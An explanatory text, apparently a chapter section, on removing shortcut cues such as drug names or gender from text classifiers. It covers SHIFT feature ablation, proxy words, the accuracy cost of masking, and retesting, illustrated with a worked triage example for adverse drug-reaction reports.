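1. They found the 67 internal features that most affected the classifier's predictions.
2. They looked at the texts that activated each feature most strongly and the words it made more likely, and judged 55 of the features irrelevant to the profession.
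3. They switched off those 55 features.
4. As an optional step, they trained the classifier again on the original biographies.

They tested the result on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The middle column shows how often the predictions matched the person's gender, so 50% (chance) is ideal.

| Classifier | Correct profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
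| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 neurons switched off | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT and further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT almost matched a classifier trained on balanced data, without using any labelled examples that contradicted the shortcut. This makes it attractive for drugs with very few serious reports. Switching off individual neurons worked much less well, even though the researchers used the balanced data to choose which neurons to switch off.

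The experiment favoured the method, however, because the language model was tiny, with 70 million parameters, and the people judging the features knew that gender was the shortcut. Features would be harder to judge if the shortcut were a drug name. An internal feature that responds to "paracetamol" might also respond to overdoses and liver damage, so switching it off would remove good evidence along with the shortcut.

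Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, replaced the human judge with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also extended the test to Amazon reviews and to Gemma 2 2B, a larger model. They measure success as a share of the possible improvement:

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{balanced}} - A_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $A$ is accuracy before the removal, after it, and for a classifier trained directly on the intended label. By this measure, SHIFT without further training achieved 86% of the possible improvement in the original experiment. It also improved biased classifiers in the new tests, but the automated judge agreed only moderately with human labels and tended to miss relevant features. Karvonen and colleagues also found no clear rule for how many features to switch off. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), which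 applied a version of SHIFT to the same collection of biographies, chose the number by testing on labelled data. This works, but it requires the kind of examples that SHIFT was designed to do without.

The 2026 follow-ups give mixed guidance. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) still illustrates SHIFT with gender and professions. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), switching off any one of eight internal features in an image classifier changed none of its predictions, apparently because the evidence was spread over many features. So a developer who switches off one "paracetamol" feature may see no effect, even if the model relies on the drug's name.

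Switching off several features at once can have a large effect. In one experiment in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), removing nine selected features cut a language model's accuracy on a task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine others with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. Some features also contributed to several tasks, so removing them could harm performance on other tasks. A triage team could use the same control by comparing the effect of removing the suspect features with the effect of removing random ones that are equally active.

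*Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a way to choose parts of a network without a person judging each one. It keeps only the parts that are still selected when the example data change slightly, and the parts it discards are often linked to spurious cues. On two collections of unusual photographs, the remaining parts reached 93% and 94% accuracy, compared with 20% and 7% for the full model. But a shortcut that runs through a whole archive of safety reports could survive this selection, because changing a few reports would not affect it.

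Eshuijs and colleagues instead switched off the attention heads that used actors' names to classify film reviews. This cut the average accuracy loss caused by misleading names from 30 points to 6, and changed accuracy on reviews with the original names by less than one point. The "negative" name now lowered accuracy on positive reviews by less than one point, but the "positive" name still lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 11. The researchers had located the heads using only the "negative" name, which may explain the difference. A repair based on one drug should therefore be tested on others. The researchers also warn that later heads can take over the work of those switched off.

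### When other words reveal the same thing

Even perfect removal of a drug's name can leave proxies, features that carry much of the same information. Suppose the word "counter", as in "bought over the counter", appears in 25 serious and 250 non-serious reports. It divides the odds by 10. For a report that contains "hospital" and "counter", with the drug's name hidden, naive Bayes gives

$$\text{odds} = 1 \times 8 \times \frac{25/1000}{250/1000} = 0.8$$

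Hiding the name "drug A" raises the report's probability from 0.05 to 0.44, but the classifier still misses it at a cut-off of 0.5.

Naive Bayes calculates each word's factor separately, so "counter" has the same influence whether or not the name is present. Most other classifiers learn all their weights together. If "drug A" and "counter" often occur in the same reports, they may give "counter" more weight after the name is removed.

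De-Arteaga and colleagues found signs of this in nearly 400,000 biographies from 28 occupations. After deleting names and pronouns, they trained new classifiers to predict gender from the remaining text. They used equal numbers of men and women from each occupation, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. A word-count model reached 65.5% accuracy and a neural network 68.2%. Words such as "women", "husband" and "mother" were among the strongest remaining clues. The occupation classifier also gave more attention weight to "women" when it was trained without names and pronouns.

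Deleting the explicit words reduced the differences in recall between men and women, but large gaps remained in some occupations. So many words had some correlation with gender that the researchers considered it infeasible to delete them all. Over-the-counter drugs probably pose the same problem, because words such as "pharmacy", "headache" and "tablet" may correlate with them. Some of these words also describe the patient's condition, so a triage classifier may need them.

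Developers can run a similar check on masked safety reports by training a small classifier to predict whether the hidden drug is sold over the counter, using equal numbers of serious and non-serious reports for each kind of drug. Accuracy well above 50% would show that proxies remain, but not that the triage classifier uses them. To test that, the developers would still need to edit the suspected proxies and see whether the triage classifier's predictions change.

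### What hiding the name costs

A drug's name can contain real information about risk, and hiding it affects every drug. Suppose the invented training set also includes drug C, a chemotherapy drug with 120 serious and 20 non-serious reports. Its name multiplies the odds by 6. For both drugs, 40% of serious reports and 5% of non-serious ones mention a hospital, and the reports contain no other evidence. With a cut-off of 0.5, the results are:

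| Drug | Serious reports | Caught with name visible | Caught with name hidden | False alarms, visible | False alarms, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 10 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Drug C | 120 | 120 | 48 | 20 | 1 |

With the names hidden, the classifier catches 4 more serious reports on drug A but misses 72 more on drug C. Those 72 do not mention a hospital, so they now score exactly 0.50. Lowering the cut-off slightly would flag all 310 reports on the two drugs, because the classifier can no longer distinguish a vague report on a chemotherapy drug from one on a painkiller. The example exaggerates the harm from hiding names, since real descriptions usually contain more evidence.

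In the experiments, how much performance drops seems to depend on how much the hidden words contribute to the task. Removing pronouns and first names hardly affected the accuracy of the occupation classifiers, whereas replacing identity words lowered the F-measure for toxic comments by 0.12. This may be because abuse often targets a group, so the group's name is part of the evidence. In triage, performance should drop most for reports that describe the outcome vaguely.

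One compromise is to hide the drug name from the classifier and handle known risks with a separate rule. For example, the rule could send every vague report on a chemotherapy drug to an expert early. Safety experts can read, debate and change such a rule, which they can't easily do with an association learned by a transformer.

### Replacing the model

The developers in the over-the-counter case could also have rejected their model and used another. This is reasonable if the alternative relies less on drug names, but a new model trained on the same reports is exposed to the same correlation. In the biographies, the word-count model, the averaged word embeddings and the neural network all had lower recall for whichever gender was less common in an occupation. Two models can also learn partly different shortcuts from the same data, as the edited sentence pairs showed with BERT and RoBERTa,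 so the replacement may fix the drug-name problem but introduce a different shortcut.

Even retraining the same model can change the result. When Kennedy and colleagues trained BERT ten times on the Gab posts, the standard deviation was 7 points for recall and nearly 5 points for accuracy on news articles. A developer who compared single runs of the old and new models could easily mistake this variation for an improvement.

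Developers can use this variation by training several candidates and keeping the one least affected by drug names, but its score will be too high. Suppose ten candidates each have a true recall of 50% on serious reports about over-the-counter drugs, and the developers test them on 20 such reports. The best candidate would typically catch 13 or 14 by chance. The developers should therefore measure the chosen model's recall again on reports that were not used to choose it.

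A simpler model gives developers more control but performs worse overall. In a word-count classifier, they can read the weight of every drug name and set it to zero, although proxies for those names would keep their weights. On the Gab posts, a word-count model had an F-measure of 0.60, compared with 0.68 for BERT, and removing the listed words reduced the word-count model's score to 0.53.

### Testing again after any exclusion

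The drug-name swap test can be misleading after masking. If the software replaces every drug name with "the medicine", the classifier receives identical texts for the original report and the edited copy, so its prediction cannot change. Passing the test then shows only that the software recognised both names. A developer could wrongly conclude that the shortcut is gone while the word "counter" still causes missed reports.

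A more informative retest would include these checks:

1. Insert brand names, misspellings and newly approved drugs into raw reports, and pass them through the whole system, including the masking software.
2. Measure recall on new serious reports, separately for over-the-counter and prescription drugs, using the withheld product field to sort them.
3. Remove suspected proxies from missed reports and compare the effect with that of harmless edits of a similar size.
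4. Compare missed reports and false alarms before and after the exclusion for all groups of drugs, especially those with a high risk of serious reactions.

Suppose that after masking, recall rises from 10% to 40% for over-the-counter drugs and stays at 93% for prescription drugs. Masking has helped, but proxies, missed names or vaguer descriptions may still be causing errors. If recall for prescription drugs drops to 80% instead, the developers have to decide whether the gain is worth the loss, using the number of serious reports in each group as well as the percentages. They should repeat these checks whenever they change the list of names, the reporting form or the model.
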